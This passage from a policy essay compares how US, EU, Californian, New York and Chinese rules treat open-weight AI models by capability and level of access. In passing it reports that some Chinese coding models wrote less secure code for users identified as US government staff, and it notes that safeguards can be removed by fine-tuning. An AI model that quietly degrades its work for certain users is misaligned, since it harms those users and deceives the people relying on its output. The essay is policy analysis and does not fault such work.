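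American export law has been much more lenient with published weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It exempted published weights, and the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. Under the rule, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign laboratory but not to post them for everyone. The exemption makes sense in export law, since a licence restricts who receives something and publication leaves no recipient to check, but it is a backwards way to manage misuse because it puts no limit on the widest release.

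An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would not fully contain them and would reduce US innovation and influence. It favors choosing how to release each model according to its risk, which is close to what a risk matrix does. A later essay in Just Security accepts that export controls can gain time, but questions whether they can determine which country leads once open weights spread.

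Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but thinks export controls still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious chokepoint, since a company needs it to train a model before it can publish the weights. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the Commerce Department announced a rule in November 2026 meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted AI chips remotely through foreign data centres. Such a rule may delay a strong model, but it applies whether or not the developer will publish the weights.

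### The European Union's two tests

The EU's AI Act has the most developed binding rules. Providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties because much of that information is already public.

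The exemption depends on the licence as well as the weights. Users must be free to use, change and share the model, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or impose special terms above a certain number of users. GLM-5.2 appears to qualify under its MIT licence. GLM-5.3 probably doesn't, because its licence requires some large companies to pass a security review. The review is Z.ai's attempt to keep a little control over its biggest hosts, and it could mean more paperwork for the company in Europe.

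The EU AI Act's exemption for open models does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities or reach. One sign of reach is at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. These heavier duties therefore depend on capability, mostly estimated from computing power, and openness reduces only the lighter duties.

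Under the code of practice, signatories must make their safeguards robust enough for the way they plan to release the model, including against jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. The code's example safeguards include limiting a model to vetted users, widening access gradually and holding the weights back at first. A signatory may go ahead only if it judges the remaining systemic risk acceptable. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream companies.

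The code exempts signatories from its security standard for a model's weights if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The exception applies the idea of marginal risk, since thieves would gain little from stealing such a model. As a result, every strong open release, including one from outside Europe, exempts more closed models from the security commitment. Comparing models only on overall capability could also miss some risks. A hosted model could trail GLM-5.3 overall but contain much more knowledge about viruses, which would make its weights worth stealing.

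The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A host can obey such an order within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but a developer can't recall copies of weights it has made public. The Commission's best tools against open-weight developers are therefore those it can use before release, such as asking how the developer tested for hostile fine-tuning.

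The law applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, including by putting weights on a public site for download. Collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in Europe could be difficult.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including their later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

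The law gives unusual attention to internal use. Large developers must cover it in their frameworks and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks it creates. Most rules start to apply when a model reaches customers, but this law covers an access level at which a company may be running its most capable models long before anyone else knows about them.

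SB 53 sets no common rule for when a model is too dangerous to publish. If a company's framework allowed it to release the weights of a model with a high cyber rating, the company could do so as long as it followed its own procedure. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than an AI foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model adds nothing new. This prevents developers from using each release to argue that the next one is harmless.

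New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban, which was the closest either state came to a rule on access.

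The future of both laws depends partly on the federal government. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, described a bipartisan draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. Since then, the Democrats have won both houses of Congress and six more governorships. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the states may now move faster than Congress.

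### China

China's binding rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues point out that they mainly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules cover services offered to the public inside China, so they do not apply to someone abroad who downloads a Chinese company's weights.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has addressed open models more directly. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open base model can spread to everything built on it and that open release can make it easier for criminals to train harmful models. It suggests grading AI risks by the setting in which a system is used, its capability and its scale of use. Scale of use partly reflects level of access, but it is a better measure of risk for biased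 output than for weapons. The framework is guidance, and it doesn't give a grade at which developers should keep model weights private.

Chinese policy has strongly favoured openness, but there were signs of change in 2026. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a rare chance to encourage open source, but he also warned about how AI was advancing. The Wire China concluded that limits may now be necessary. In a joint report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Both committees are hostile to Beijing, and the plan may come to nothing. They also note that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, which may have more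 to do with revenue than with safety.

### Should duties follow capability, access or both?

The American system can apply less scrutiny to a model at a more dangerous level of access. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model turns out to be excellent at writing exploits. If the company publishes the weights, the model is exempt from voluntary federal tests, but if the company hosts it, the model is not exempt. California's duties don't apply to the published model because it is below the state's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU's systemic-risk duties do apply, because the model is above the EU's threshold.

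Few people dispute that weaker models deserve lighter treatment, which is the starting point of the case for duties that depend on both capability and access. A rule that treated all downloads alike would burden the universities and hobbyists who publish thousands of small models that can't do much harm. But capability is hard to measure. Training compute is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but a compute threshold might put GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same side of the line, despite the large gap in their ability to build exploits. Direct tests like the NSA's measure capability better, though they cost more and cover only the harms that somebody has thought to test for.

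The case also depends on the same model being riskier at some levels of access than at others. For weapons and cyber attacks, the usual arguments for open weights imply a smaller difference in risk between hosted and published models, but they don't justify testing open-weight models less. Biased output follows a different pattern, so a rule that became stricter as access widened would be wrong for that risk.

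The EU's code relies roughly on a duty based on capability. Developers must reduce risk to an acceptable level, so they must already consider how they will release the model. A strong enough duty of this kind could make a separate access rule unnecessary, but it depends on the developer's own estimate, which is harder for an outsider to check than whether the weights are public. A regulator could instead use capability to decide whether a model needs special treatment, then use the planned access to decide what the developer has to show. For a hosted model, the developer would have to show working filters, monitoring and vetting. For public weights, it would have to show tests of the most dangerous version a capable group could make, which an outside reviewer completes before publication. This would be stricter than any of the laws above, though only slightly stricter for a company that already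 follows the EU's code.

### Foreign weights

A government also has to be able to change what attackers can get, and a national rule can't recall weights published abroad. According to an essay in Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June export order and advertised it as a model without borders. Z.ai almost certainly prepared the release before the order, but the timing still illustrated the limits of a national rule. The House committees call GLM-5.3 the more serious case because users can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing power.

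As with marginal risk in general, the objection is strongest against a ban on models that are no better than the best foreign open-weight model. Its strength also varies by harm. If a foreign model has caught up in cyber attacks but not in biology, a rule on biology still works.

A government can control how people and companies at home use foreign weights. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the House committees made 12 recommendations. These include barring Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and not letting cyber security grants pay for them. An order made public in October already bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. The administration is also considering a rule that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

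These measures rate a model by who made it, and they protect its users. That makes sense if the worry is a hidden backdoor or dependence on a foreign supplier, but it doesn't stop criminals from using the model to attack others. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Forbidding the banks to use DeepSeek would not have protected them from this attack.

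The evidence for the threat to users is mixed. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the House report vague about specific risks and says any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. DoorDash, one of the three companies the committees studied, told them it treats its models' output as untrusted and checks the files cryptographically. Both are good precautions whatever country a model comes from. But in 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the US government. There is no public evidence that a state has planted a backdoor in a Chinese model.

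Price may matter more than any of this. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to the committees' figures. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that routes queries to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees therefore also want an American open-weight programme with public computing power. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

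### A safe harbour for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that Congress give leading American laboratories the antitrust safe harbour they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models by Chinese rivals. In return, the laboratories would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided that each model first passed an independent risk evaluation.

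Of these proposals, this one most clearly requires a dangerous-capability test before a model's weights can be made public. It also partly answers the objection about foreign weights, since people who now build on Chinese models would have an alternative with better safeguards. In tests by CAISI in 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. But better safeguards help honest users most, since criminals can remove them from either kind of model.

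The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of models suited to such releases is narrow. They must be strong enough to beat the Chinese models and safe enough to publish, and releasing them must not threaten the laboratories' own intellectual property. GLM-5.3 has narrowed the range further for cyber security, because it is the model to beat and is close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. A laboratory could try to publish a model that is good at ordinary programming and poor at exploits, but nobody has shown that the model would stay poor at exploits after fine-tuning.

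A fixed schedule also makes it harder for evaluators to fail a model in February when they know that Congress, customers and the laboratory all expect a release in March. Trading antitrust protection for open releases therefore requires a rule for models that fail. If a laboratory that published nothing lost its protection, it would lose the right to cooperate on security just when its models had become too dangerous to release. Letting it keep the protection would be safer, but an independent body would then have to confirm that the model had failed. Otherwise, a company could avoid open releases by submitting models it knew would not pass.
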